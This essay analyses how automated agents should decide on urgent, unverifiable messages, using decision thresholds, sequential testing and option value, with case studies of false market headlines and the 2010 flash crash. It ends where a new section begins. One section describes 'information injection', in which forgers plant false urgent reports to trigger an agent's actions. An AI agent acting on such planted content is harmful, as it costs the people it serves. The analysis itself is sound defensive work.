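# How automated agents should act on urgent, high-stakes information they cannot verify in time

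## The decision problem and its arithmetic

An automated agent is a program that acts on information without waiting for a person to approve each step. They trade shares, block network traffic, pay invoices, remove posts and steer vehicles. Any of them can receive a message that calls for immediate action but that nobody can confirm in time. The message may be true, mistaken or forged, and both acting and waiting can do serious harm.

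Suppose a wholesale company lets an agent run its payments. At 14:00 the agent receives a message in the name of the company's bank. It says that thieves have copied the keys that authorise the company's transfers and will send $10m abroad at 14:05, and that the company should cancel the keys now. Cancelling the keys stops every payment until the next day. This saves the $10m if the thieves exist, but if they don't, the company pays its suppliers late and loses $2m. The agent can ring the bank's fraud desk, which takes ten minutes on average to give an answer.

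The deadline, here 14:05, is the last moment when action can prevent the loss. Cancelling the keys when there are no thieves is a false action, and leaving them in place when there are thieves is a missed action. The base rate is the share of all messages of this kind that are genuine.

Provenance is evidence of who sent a message and through which channel. A valid digital signature from the bank would be good provenance, but it would not show that the thieves exist, since the bank's staff may have made a mistake or an intruder may be using the bank's systems. The false news alert of 2013 came from the Associated Press's real Twitter account, which hackers had taken over. The agent also needs corroboration of what the message says, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the first one, such as an entry in the company's own log showing that someone used the keys from an unknown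 machine. A second message from the same bank address would not be corroboration, because it comes from the same source.

The agent can act in full, do nothing, wait and verify, or escalate, which means passing the decision to a human or a higher authority. It can also take a provisional action, a limited step that reduces the possible loss and that the company can undo if the message proves false. Here the provisional action is a hold on transfers to accounts the company has never paid before. A pause, which temporarily stops an agent's activity or a whole system's, also gives time to check. Whichever option it chooses, the agent needs a default action, which is what it does if the deadline arrives with no verdict and no human answer. If the designers don't choose a default, it is usually to do nothing.

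### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the message is true, L the loss from a missed action and F the loss from a false action. Compared with doing nothing, acting saves L with probability p and costs F with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is therefore pL − (1 − p)F, which is positive only when

p > F / (F + L).

With L at $10m and F at $2m, the threshold is 2/12, or 16.7%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If they are equal, the agent should act on any message that is more likely true than false. Here, failing to act on a true message costs five times as much as acting on a false one, so the agent should act even on a message that is probably false, as long as the odds against it are less than five to one.

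Doctors and judges use the same rule when they must decide before they have all the facts. Doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). American judges face the problem when they consider a preliminary injunction, an order that binds one party before the trial has settled who is right. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote that a judge should grant the order if the probability that refusing it would be a mistake, times the irreparable harm of that mistake, exceeds the probability that granting it would be a mistake, times the harm of that mistake. Rearranging this inequality gives the threshold above.

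The probability p is harder to estimate. Suppose that one message in 50 of this kind is genuine, and that this message has features (the right account numbers, a plausible account of the theft) that are five times as likely to appear in genuine messages as in the rest. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds before looking at the message are 1 to 49. Multiplying by five gives 5 to 49, so p is 5/54, or about 9.3%.

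The result surprises people who look at the features and forget the base rate, but counting messages makes it clearer. Of 1,000 such messages, 20 are genuine and 980 are not. If the features appear in half of the genuine messages and a tenth of the others, the agent sees them in 10 genuine messages and 98 false or mistaken ones. Only 10 of those 108 messages are genuine, which is again 9.3%. Even though the features are five times as common in genuine messages as in the others, about nine in ten messages that have them are false or mistaken.

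At 9.3%, p is below the 16.7% threshold, so the agent should not cancel the keys on this evidence. A second clue of the same strength would raise p to 34%, and a third would raise it to 72%, but only if the clues are independent of each other, so three copies of one rumour count as one clue.

### What waiting, holding and asking are worth

Doing nothing is the baseline for the other options, so its value is zero. Cancelling the keys at once is worth 0.093 × $10m − 0.907 × $2m, which is $0.93m − $1.81m, or about −$0.89m.

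Waiting to verify means ringing the fraud desk and cancelling the keys only if the desk confirms the theft before 14:05. Suppose the time to an answer is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes, so the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the caller has already waited. The chance of an answer within five minutes is then 1 − e^(−5/10), or 39.3%. The agent saves the $10m only if the message is true and the answer comes in time, so waiting is worth 0.093 × 0.393 × $10m = $0.36m. A false message costs nothing, because the agent does nothing by default.

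The hold on unfamiliar accounts would stop 70% of the theft, saving $7m if the message is true, but would cost $0.2m in late fees if it is false. The hold takes a few minutes to reach all the bank's channels, so the agent must start it at once or not at all. With a 0.093 probability that the message is true, the hold's expected value is 0.093 × $7m − 0.907 × $0.2m = $0.65m − $0.18m, or $0.47m.

Finally, the agent can place the hold and call the fraud desk while the hold is in force. If the message is true, the hold is certain to save $7m, and there is a 39.3% chance that a timely answer saves the remaining $3m, for an average saving of $8.18m. The expected value is therefore 0.093 × $8.18m − $0.18m = $0.58m. This is slightly too low because it includes the full $0.2m cost for every false message, even those the desk clears after a minute.

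| Option | Saved if the message is true | Cost if it is false | Value against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the keys at once | $10m | $2m | −$0.89m |
| Wait and verify | $3.93m on average | none | +$0.36m |
| Hold | $7m | $0.2m | +$0.47m |
| Hold while verifying | $8.18m on average | $0.2m | +$0.58m |

The ranking depends on how much of the theft the hold stops. A hold that stopped only half would be worth $0.28m by itself, less than a phone call, but using both would still be worth more than using either alone.

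The same formula gives a threshold for the hold of 0.2 / (0.2 + 7), or 2.8%. Going from the hold to full cancellation saves a further $3m if the message is true and costs a further $1.8m if it is false, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 1.8 / 4.8, or 37.5%. If no verdict has arrived by 14:05, the right default is therefore to do nothing below 2.8%, keep the hold between 2.8% and 37.5%, and cancel the keys above that. The single threshold of 16.7% applies only to an agent that must choose between doing nothing and cancelling. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, found a similar middle band for doctors who can run a test. The doctor withholds treatment below a lower threshold and treats without testing above an upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

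The value of escalating to a human can be calculated in the same way as the value of verification, but must also account for human error. Suppose the company's treasurer picks up within five minutes half the time, and judges such messages correctly nine times in ten, whether they are true or false. Asking the treasurer is then worth 0.5 × (0.093 × 0.9 × $10m − 0.907 × 0.1 × $2m), or $0.33m. This value depends entirely on the treasurer knowing something the agent does not. A treasurer who sees only the same message cannot improve on the 9.3% estimate, so asking would only use up the five minutes.

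### Gathering evidence against a deadline

The theory of when to stop collecting evidence grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War. A captain objected that a firing trial of fixed length could waste ammunition, since an experienced ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds which method was better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the observer calculates how many times likelier the data so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, continues while that ratio stays between two fixed limits, and decides as soon as it crosses one. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with equal or lower error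 rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's limits stay fixed because his problem sets no limit on how long the decision-maker can keep observing. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline that the decision-maker may know only roughly. Their model gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a small penalty c for each unit of time, and a penalty d for missing the deadline. Since d is at least one half, a guess is never worse than no answer. The solution works backwards from the end. At the last moment, waiting can only bring the penalty d, so the decision-maker picks the likelier hypothesis. One step earlier, another observation is worth the time penalty only if p is close to 50%, because otherwise it could not change the choice. A step before that, the range of p worth investigating is a little wider. The two limits therefore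 start apart and move closer over time until they meet.

In the payments example the errors have different costs, so without a hold the limits would converge on 16.7% instead of 50%. An agent should accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches. If it insists on the same standard of proof to the end, it has implicitly chosen inaction. Frazier and Yu also found in their simulations that the limits converge earlier when the deadline is more uncertain, so an agent that knows only that the theft will happen "soon" should decide sooner than one that knows it will happen at 14:05.

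How much sooner depends on how much harm delay does before the deadline. If it does none, there is no reason to decide early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) studies a reward that stays constant until a fixed deadline and then drops to zero, and shows that the best test is the one designed for the evidence expected at the deadline. For measurements with bell-curve noise, this test never rejects the starting hypothesis early, because later observations could outweigh the evidence so far. With yes-or-no observations, it can sometimes reject early. If cancelling the keys takes effect instantly, it is better for the payments agent to cancel them at 14:04 than at 14:00, even at a p of 60%, because the fraud desk may call back in between. Real systems seldom have such a sharp cut-off, and an agent that plans to act in the last second needs to know that its clock is accurate.

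The checks can run late. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, let the decision-maker abandon a check under way. They found that this option does not change the expected total cost when the cost of a check is known only once the check is finished. The phone call to the fraud desk is similar. Hanging up after four minutes and dialling again gains nothing, because the wait starts afresh, but ringing two independent desks at once raises the chance of an answer within five minutes from 39% to 63%.

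Frazier and Yu's most questionable assumption is that the deadline is independent of the evidence. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), an early treatment of artificial agents that compute under time limits, similarly allows for a "herald", a signal that announces an impending deadline, and defines it as appearing exactly when the deadline does. An urgent message also announces a deadline, but anyone can write one. A forger chooses the deadline along with the rest of the text. A short deadline is easy to claim and useful to the forger, because moving it from five minutes to one cuts the value of waiting to verify from $0.36m to $0.09m. An agent should therefore take a short deadline with no evident reason into account when estimating p, as well as treating it as a limit on the time for doing so.

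### The value of keeping options open

The literature on the case for provisional action began with decisions about land and dams. Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce a project's net benefit and so justify restricting it to some extent. Claude Henry reached a similar result that year and called it the irreversibility effect. The OECD defines the relevant quantity, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

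*Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument in two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is irreversible, or leave it and choose again later. If the planner will learn the true benefits before the second choice, the expected value of leaving the land alone is the average of what the best choice yields in each case. If the planner will learn nothing, it is only what the best single choice yields on average. The difference between these values is the option value, which is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion.

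The same difference can be calculated for the payments example. If the agent knew for certain whether the message was true, it would cancel the keys only when it was, which is worth $0.93m on average. Without a verdict, cancelling would lose $0.89m on average, so the agent does better to leave the keys active, which is worth zero. Knowing the truth is therefore worth $0.93m, and a 39% chance of knowing it in time is worth $0.36m, the value of waiting calculated above.

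The decision to develop land can be postponed, but this one has a deadline. At 14:05 the money is gone, so doing nothing becomes as final as cancelling the keys. "When in doubt, wait" is therefore bad advice for an agent with two irreversible choices. Here the hold has the option value, because it is the only step that leaves part of both outcomes open after the deadline.

The prospect of learning more does not always favour the more reversible choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed that it does when the irreversible choice is all or nothing. It also does in a model of a planner paving farmland for highways, who paves less now if more information is coming. But people who decide how much to save before learning the return on their savings can go either way. Spending is irreversible, so better information later is a reason to save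 more. Better information also makes the future more comfortable, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the second reason outweighs the first when the saver's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of distaste for risk, is above 1. A firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards, can also go either way. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the firm may order more machines when it expects to learn more, because without them it could not profit from a high price.

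Economists still disagree about how much this matters. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the effect holds widely and that the true exceptions are special cases, probably of little practical importance. Their case rests partly on a looser definition of the effect, which counts a decision as flexible if it is close to the one that leaves the most options later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* accepts that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, but finds that it holds if information is worth more to a more flexible decision-maker.

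Epstein's all-or-nothing case applies to an agent with a yes-or-no decision and losses counted in dollars, so the usual presumption in favour of reversible steps holds. A more important exception is that the presumption can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the new information, as Charlier (1997) showed in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. If the fraud desk never answered, and the only way to find out whether thieves held the keys was to cancel them and see whose transfers failed, the agent would learn nothing by waiting.

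### When the sender knows the rule

Forgers and thieves respond to what the agent does, so its behaviour affects how often the messages it receives are false. The analysis so far has assumed that it doesn't. If the agent reliably places a hold whenever a message has the right account numbers and a plausible story, people who gain from a hold will send such messages. They don't need to give the agent any instructions, because a false report of stolen keys is enough. Placing false content among the material that an agent treats as evidence is called information injection.

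Suppose that fakes rise tenfold, so that there are 490 other messages for each genuine one instead of 49. With the same features, the odds are 5 to 490, and p falls to about 1%. That is below the hold's threshold of 2.8%, so each hold now loses $0.13m on average instead of gaining $0.47m. The message itself looks no different, so an agent that still relies on last year's base rate will keep placing holds that lose money without noticing. The 1% estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new fakes are no better than the old ones. If forgers copy the features perfectly, the features carry no information and p drops to 0.2%. Verification is still worth $0.04m a message, provided that ten times as many calls do not slow the fraud desk down.

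Refusing to act on urgent messages also invites abuse. A thief who knows that the company ignores warnings can take his time stealing the keys, because the company won't act even on a true alert from the bank.

Invented figures show how badly the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a fake warning costs $1,000 to produce and earns a rival firm $100,000 if the company cancels its keys. Forgery is then profitable if the agent obeys more than 1% of fakes. Suppose also that copying the keys costs a thief $1m and earns $10m if the agent ignores the true warning. Theft is then profitable if the agent ignores more than 10% of true warnings. The agent must therefore obey fewer than 1% of fakes to deter the forger and at least 90% of true warnings to deter the thief. If it cannot tell the two kinds of message apart, it will obey both at the same rate, so no rule can deter both the forger and the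 thief, even one that obeys at random.

The agent can change these figures by accepting only messages that carry the bank's signature, so that a forger has to break into the bank first. Once a forgery costs $95,000, the agent can obey nine in ten signed messages and deter both parties. Requiring a signature makes lying more expensive, though the content of a signed message may still be false. The agent can also place a hold instead of cancelling the keys. A hold does a tenth of the damage, and if the rival's gain shrinks in proportion, so does its reason to forge. But a hold is a weaker deterrent to theft. A thief who expects one still gets away with $3m for an outlay of $1m, and even a hold with verification leaves the thief $1.8m on average.

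The forger and the thief may also be the same person. Someone who has copied the keys can send the company several hundred false alarms in the weeks before using the keys. Each alarm that the agent obeys costs the company money. If the agent correctly learns from these alarms that such messages are nearly always false, it will ignore the true warning when the bank sends it.

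## False headlines that moved markets

In a share market, other traders set the deadline, as the thieves did in the payments example. If a share trades at $12 but would be worth $1 in a bankruptcy, its price will fall as soon as enough people believe the company is bankrupt. A holder who wants close to $12 has to sell before then, and may have no more than a few minutes. In each of the four episodes below, prices moved sharply before any official denial.

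### An old story read as new

In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday 7 September 2008 the same article apparently appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, with no date showing it was from 2002. Google's news crawler found the page and added it to the search results. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened next from that week's press reports.

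On Monday morning an employee of a financial research firm came across the article. According to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008), the firm was Income Securities Advisors and the employee had searched Google for "united bankruptcy 2008". At about 10:53 the employee sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminal service, which trading desks use for news and prices. United's shares, then at $11.85, began to plunge at about 10:57 and touched $3.00 at 11:00. Bloomberg's own newsroom published a headline at about 11:03, after the price had hit bottom. The shares were back at around $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

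Each party in the chain assumed that the one before it had the date right, and nobody forged anything. Schaper reported for NPR at the time that the research firm insisted Google had dated the story 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said its content clearly related to 2002. Both may have been right, because the date a program finds a page can differ from the date of the events the page describes.

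The best check was in the article itself, which mentioned a United share price of 97 cents, although the shares had opened at around $12 that morning. A trading program has access to live prices, so it could have compared the two figures in less time than it took to place an order. A real bankruptcy filing also leaves a court record, but checking for one would have taken longer.

### A hijacked account

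At 13:07 New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. They had taken over the account after sending AP staff phishing emails. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 140 points (about 1%) in roughly two minutes. At the low, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had lost about $136bn in market value. Within minutes, AP journalists warned from their own accounts that the message was false, and the president's press secretary told reporters that Obama was fine. By about 13:13 the Dow had regained nearly all of its loss.

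Most readers judge a message by its source, and this one came from the real account of a reliable news agency. But the AP also sends its news to subscribers over its own wire, where the story did not appear. Dozens of reporters from other organisations work in the White House and would have heard two explosions. Checking the wire or those reporters' accounts would have taken a minute or two, and the price had already fallen by then.

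This is the only one of the four episodes in which better sender authentication would have solved the problem. If the AP had signed its alerts with a key kept separate from its Twitter password, the hackers could have posted the message but not signed it.

### A remark that outlets confirmed from one another

On 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of new American tariffs. At about 8:30, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the president would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". More than an hour and a half later, his answer became a headline that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

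*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) traced how the claim of a tariff pause spread. Share prices began to climb at 10:09. At 10:11 Hammer Capital, an X account with fewer than a thousand followers, posted the claim. At 10:13 an account called Walter Bloomberg, unconnected to Bloomberg News, repeated it to 850,000 followers. Presenters on the business channel CNBC, trying to explain the rally on air, said that Hassett had "apparently" been saying this, and the channel showed the claim in a banner. Reuters then published a story citing CNBC. At 10:33 CNBC's Washington correspondent reported that the White House called the claim "fake news", and Reuters withdrew its story.

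NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* reports a $2.4tn swing in market value between 10:08 and 10:18. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* puts the whole movement at 8% in about half an hour, although the S&P 500 ended the day only 0.2% lower.

At 10:20, a reader could have seen the same report from two X accounts, a television channel and a news agency. None of them had an independent source, so the four reports were no stronger evidence than one. In the payments example, four independent clues would have raised the probability to 93%, compared with 9.3% for one.

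The rise in prices also became part of the circular reporting. Czopek reports that the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that "given the market movement" the headline had to be credible. So traders bought because of the headline, the account repeated the headline because traders were buying, and CNBC reported it to explain why prices had risen. An agent makes the same mistake if it treats a price jump as corroboration of the news that caused it.

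The origin of the claim is still unclear. Hammer Capital said trading desks began circulating the headline at 10:09, which fits the timing of the rally, but did not name them. The account's blue badge did not show readers that it was reliable, because X sells the badge to subscribers.

A recording or transcript of the interview would have shown that the man named in the headline, who had spoken on live television that morning, never made the statement attributed to him. The market-news site ForexLive came close to making this check at 10:14, when it warned that the headline was everywhere but that its source was unclear. An agent with access to transcripts could trace every attribution to the original speaker and ignore the outlets in between. Asking the White House, which a professor of media ethics told Czopek was the missing step, took until 10:33.

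### A genuine account that was wrong

By 10 March 2026, the war with Iran had almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. That afternoon the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on X that the US Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait. If the navy could do this regularly, oil would flow again and its price would fall.

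The exact minute of the post is uncertain, but oil prices were already reacting by 13:15 in Washington. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was down 15% at about that time, according to *Oil Prices Fall 15% After US Navy Escorts Tanker Through Hormuz Strait*, an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle. West Texas Intermediate, the American benchmark, fell by as much as 19%, and a fund that holds oil futures lost $84m in market value in ten minutes, according to *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026). The market-news site investingLive (2026) wrote that the post stayed up for about 25 minutes and that all the news services picked it up.

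Bloomberg and other outlets reported the escort as fact and then had to update their stories. Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker* reports that Fox News's national security correspondent contradicted the post, citing military sources, and that the White House press secretary confirmed at that afternoon's briefing that the navy had not escorted any ships. The denial was public by 15:01. Brent rose back above $90 a barrel from a low below $82.

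The post caused only part of the day's fall in oil prices. Bloomberg's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026) reports that prices were already sliding because the G7 countries had asked the International Energy Agency to prepare for a release of emergency stocks. Even after the denial, West Texas Intermediate settled 12% down for the day.

Checking the sender would not have caught this error, because the post came from the secretary's own account and nobody had broken into it. A digital signature would have been valid too. The department blamed an incorrectly captioned video clip, and Wright called it "a miscommunication in our department." NOTUS's *Chris Wright Says He’ll Personally Review All DOE Communications* reports that he promised to approve future posts himself. That may make such errors rarer, but it gives readers no way to spot them.

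An agent needed to ask who would know whether the escort had happened. The ships belong to the navy, which Wright, as energy secretary, does not run. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) notes that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said at a Pentagon briefing earlier that day that the military was only starting to assess whether escorts were feasible. A completed escort a few hours later would have been surprising. Caine's statement was public before the post appeared, so an agent could have checked the claim against it without calling anyone. Ship-tracking data, the obvious alternative, was a poor guide that week because many vessels had switched off their transponders and interference with satellite navigation was widespread.

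Some reports from those minutes may mislead again. For example, the headline on AFP's story in the *Deccan Chronicle* presents the escort as fact. A program that finds the story in an archive, without the correction, could repeat the United mistake.

### What is known about the automated traders

Prices moved fast in all four episodes, but that is weak evidence that trading programs were responsible. People can sell within seconds of reading a headline, and in the United case about four minutes passed between the post on Bloomberg's service and the start of the plunge, which is slow for a machine. In April 2025, traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered as the rally began. None of the published accounts of the four episodes separates orders placed by programs from those placed by people.

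Lei and Li, whose work Carvalho and colleagues summarise, found that traders in United shares relied on intermarket sweep orders, which take the shares on offer at several exchanges at once. The number of trades rose and they spread over more exchanges, but they did not get larger. This pattern is consistent with programs exploiting a short-lived advantage, but also with a broker's software trading for a human client in a hurry.

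Even regulators, who can demand trading records, find it difficult to determine what triggered a burst of trading. In another case in 2026, heavy oil trading came minutes before an announcement about Iran. Hedgeweek reports that American regulators are trying to establish whether the traders had inside information, whether algorithms reacted to early news, or whether the timing was a coincidence. Some firms have pointed to a headline published shortly beforehand as a possible trigger for automated systems.

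The best evidence that traders act on a machine's reading of the news comes from ordinary days. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020) studied RavenPack, a company whose software scores news articles for traders by how relevant they are to a company and whether the news is good or bad. Important articles get high scores but would move prices anyway, so the study used the software's mistakes to measure its influence. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, it compared the original scores of Dow Jones articles with later, corrected ones. The comparison identified articles of little relevance that the software had first marked as highly relevant, and relevant articles that it had missed. An article with little relevance to a company should hardly affect its share price. If the price reacts when the software has wrongly marked the article as highly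 relevant, some traders must be following the score.

Prices and trading volumes responded faster to articles that the software covered, whatever the articles said. Inaccurate scores distorted prices slightly, but the market quickly corrected them. The software also reduced liquidity, meaning it became harder to buy or sell without moving the price. In a 2018 version of the study, von Beschwitz and colleagues added evidence that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, use the scores to bet on the direction of prices.

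These mistakes were about genuine articles, each concerning one company, and they distorted prices only slightly. A false report of a bankruptcy or an explosion is a much bigger shock. The study shows that errors in automated reading can move prices by themselves, but it can't show how much of the fall in 2008 or 2013 came from trading programs.

### How long the error stays in the price

Once the truth was out, prices recovered within minutes after the AP message, but United's share price took more than a week.

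To measure this, Carvalho and colleagues had to estimate where the shares would have gone without the false story. They used the model

r = c + β₁m + β₂a + β₃o + e,

where r is United's return, m is the return on the S&P 500, a is that of an index of the world's airlines and o is that of crude oil, all measured above the risk-free interest rate. The constants c and β come from past data, and e is whatever happened to United alone. They fitted the model to 3,394 fifteen-minute intervals between March 2008 and the last trading day before the episode, and it explained about 40% of the variation. They then fed it the actual movements of the market, the airline index and oil from 8 to 24 September, with e set to zero.

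After every investor could have known that the false story was six years old, United's shares still stayed more than two standard errors below the model's path for three trading days. They came back within one standard error on the sixth day and reached the path on the seventh. The gap averaged 19% over the rest of the first week, after the day of the false story, and 0.3% from 16 to 24 September.

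The researchers looked for a reason and did not find one. The scare did not seem to have made the shares hard to trade, since the gap between buying and selling prices was close to normal from the next day and trading volume was, if anything, high. Nor did investors seem to distrust all information about United, which would have made the price more volatile and more prone to sharp falls than it was. The collapse of Lehman Brothers a week later does not seem to explain it either. United depended on a deal with a bank that was also important to Lehman, but adding an index of financial shares to the model barely changed the results.

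Because this is a single case, unrelated bad news about United that week could also explain the gap between its share price and the model's prediction. The other airlines make this less likely. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell 26% to 32% at their lowest on the day of the false story, closed 2.5% to 5.3% down, and also took about a week to return to their predicted paths. A problem that affected only US airlines could still explain all five gaps, because the airline index was global.

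Two older hoaxes support the same conclusion. In 1999 a fake Bloomberg web page announced a takeover of Pairgain Technologies, whose shares rose by more than 30%. In 2000 a forged press release about the accounts of Emulex, another technology company, cut its share price by more than 58%. Both frauds were reportedly exposed before trading ended the same day, but Pairgain still closed 10.3% up and Emulex 6.5% down.

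### Why a firm might trade first anyway

A trading firm could still argue that it should sell at once and check the news later. Selling would spare it a large loss if the news were true, and if the news were false, the price would recover and the firm could buy its shares back, having lost little.

We can test this by applying the threshold from the payments example, F / (F + L), to United's prices. Suppose a real bankruptcy would have taken the shares to $1, close to the 97 cents in the old article. L is then the sale price minus $1. If the news was false, a firm that had sold could buy back at $11.25 when trading resumed, so F is $11.25 minus the sale price.

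| Price at which the firm sells | Saved per share if the news is true | Lost per share if it is false | Probability needed to justify selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $10 | $0.25 | 2.4% |
| $8 | $7 | $3.25 | 31.7% |
| $4 | $3 | $7.25 | 70.7% |

The argument holds for a firm that sells at $11, which should sell even on a rumour that is almost certainly false. But a firm that sells at $4 gives up shares that will soon be worth $11.25, when the price recovers. Only a few sellers can be first, and a firm usually learns whether it was one of them when it sees the price it got. A program that is fast on average but sometimes slow therefore needs a minimum sale price, since an order to sell at any price may go through at $4.

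The firm that profits most can borrow shares, sell them at $11 and buy them back at $4 a few minutes later, gaining $7 a share whether or not the bankruptcy story is true. It has no reason to spend time checking the story, because its profit depends on whether other traders believe it for the next three minutes.

The $7 comes from whoever sold at $4. The seller may have been someone who read the headline three minutes late, or a small investor whose stop-loss order triggered a sale when the price fell to a set level. A pension fund that sold United shares two days later also lost, even if nobody there had seen the story, because the price was still too low. The buyers gained what these sellers lost, so the reported figures are not losses in the ordinary sense. United's market value was about $1.2bn lower at the lowest price, but that figure applies the lowest price to every share, and only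 a small part of the shares traded near it.

The costs to the wider market are harder to count. If many firms trade before checking, a false story moves the price further, so a forger earns more from the next one. Investors who have nothing to do with the news pay more to trade when liquidity falls. A milder way for a firm to protect itself than selling is to withdraw its standing offers to buy until it has checked the story. This provisional step costs the firm little, but if most firms take it at the same moment, few buyers remain and the price drops even faster. This is one reason exchanges halt trading.

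### The trader who waited on 9 April

At about 13:18 on 9 April 2025, two days after the false report of a tariff pause, Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that he was pausing many of the new tariffs for 90 days, but not those on China. The S&P 500 closed 9.5% higher, its largest daily gain since 2008, and most of the rise came within minutes of the post.

The terms were almost the same as in Monday's headline, which the White House had called fake news. A program that had learned from Monday to treat such headlines as false, or a trader who waited for several outlets to agree, would have bought after most of the gain had passed. A trader who had bet on falling prices and waited would have taken most of the loss. Refusing to buy on Monday had been right, so a fixed rule of waiting for a second source would have given good results on Monday and poor ones after the real announcement.

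The trader did not need to wait for a second outlet, though. The president had the power to pause the tariffs, so his announcement was itself the decision, and the trader only had to check that the account was really his. Wright's post also came from a genuine account, but it could still be false because it described what another department's ships had supposedly done. Monday's headline was weaker still, because it was an anonymous account's version of an adviser's remarks about what the president might be thinking. An agent can act within seconds when the sender is announcing a decision that is the sender's to make, and keep the slower checks for reports of what someone else has said or done.

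## The 2010 flash crash and what trading pauses do

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The information in doubt was the prices themselves, since no false headline had set off the crash. When a share lost a third of its value in a minute, a trading program had no way to determine whether it had missed terrible news, its data feed was faulty or buyers had run out. Many programs stopped trading so that their owners could find out. This precaution had little downside for each firm, but together the firms removed most of the buyers from the market.

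### How the futures market ran out of buyers

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) spent almost five months reconstructing the day from trading records and interviews. They released their joint findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5% by 14:30 New York time. The E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), had also become harder to sell. Standing offers to buy it had shrunk from nearly $6bn in the morning to $2.65bn.

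At 14:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1bn, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It left this to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using methods that also took account of price and time.

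Under the 9% rule, heavy trading counts as a sign that buyers are plentiful, but much of that afternoon's trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 14:41 and 14:44. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster.

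By 14:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, all the investors who wanted to reduce their holdings for longer than a few minutes had by then sold about 80,000, while those who wanted to increase theirs had bought only about 50,000. In the four and a half minutes after 14:41, the E-Mini lost more than 5%. Standing offers to buy it had fallen to about $58m, less than 1% of the morning's level.

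At 14:45:28 the CME's computers stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The exchange had built this mechanism, called Stop Logic, to deal with chains of stop-loss orders, in which each forced sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. According to the journal version of *The Flash Crash*, the computers stop matching buyers with sellers if the orders about to be executed would move the E-Mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at that day's prices, but traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed at 14:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

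### When each firm pauses alone

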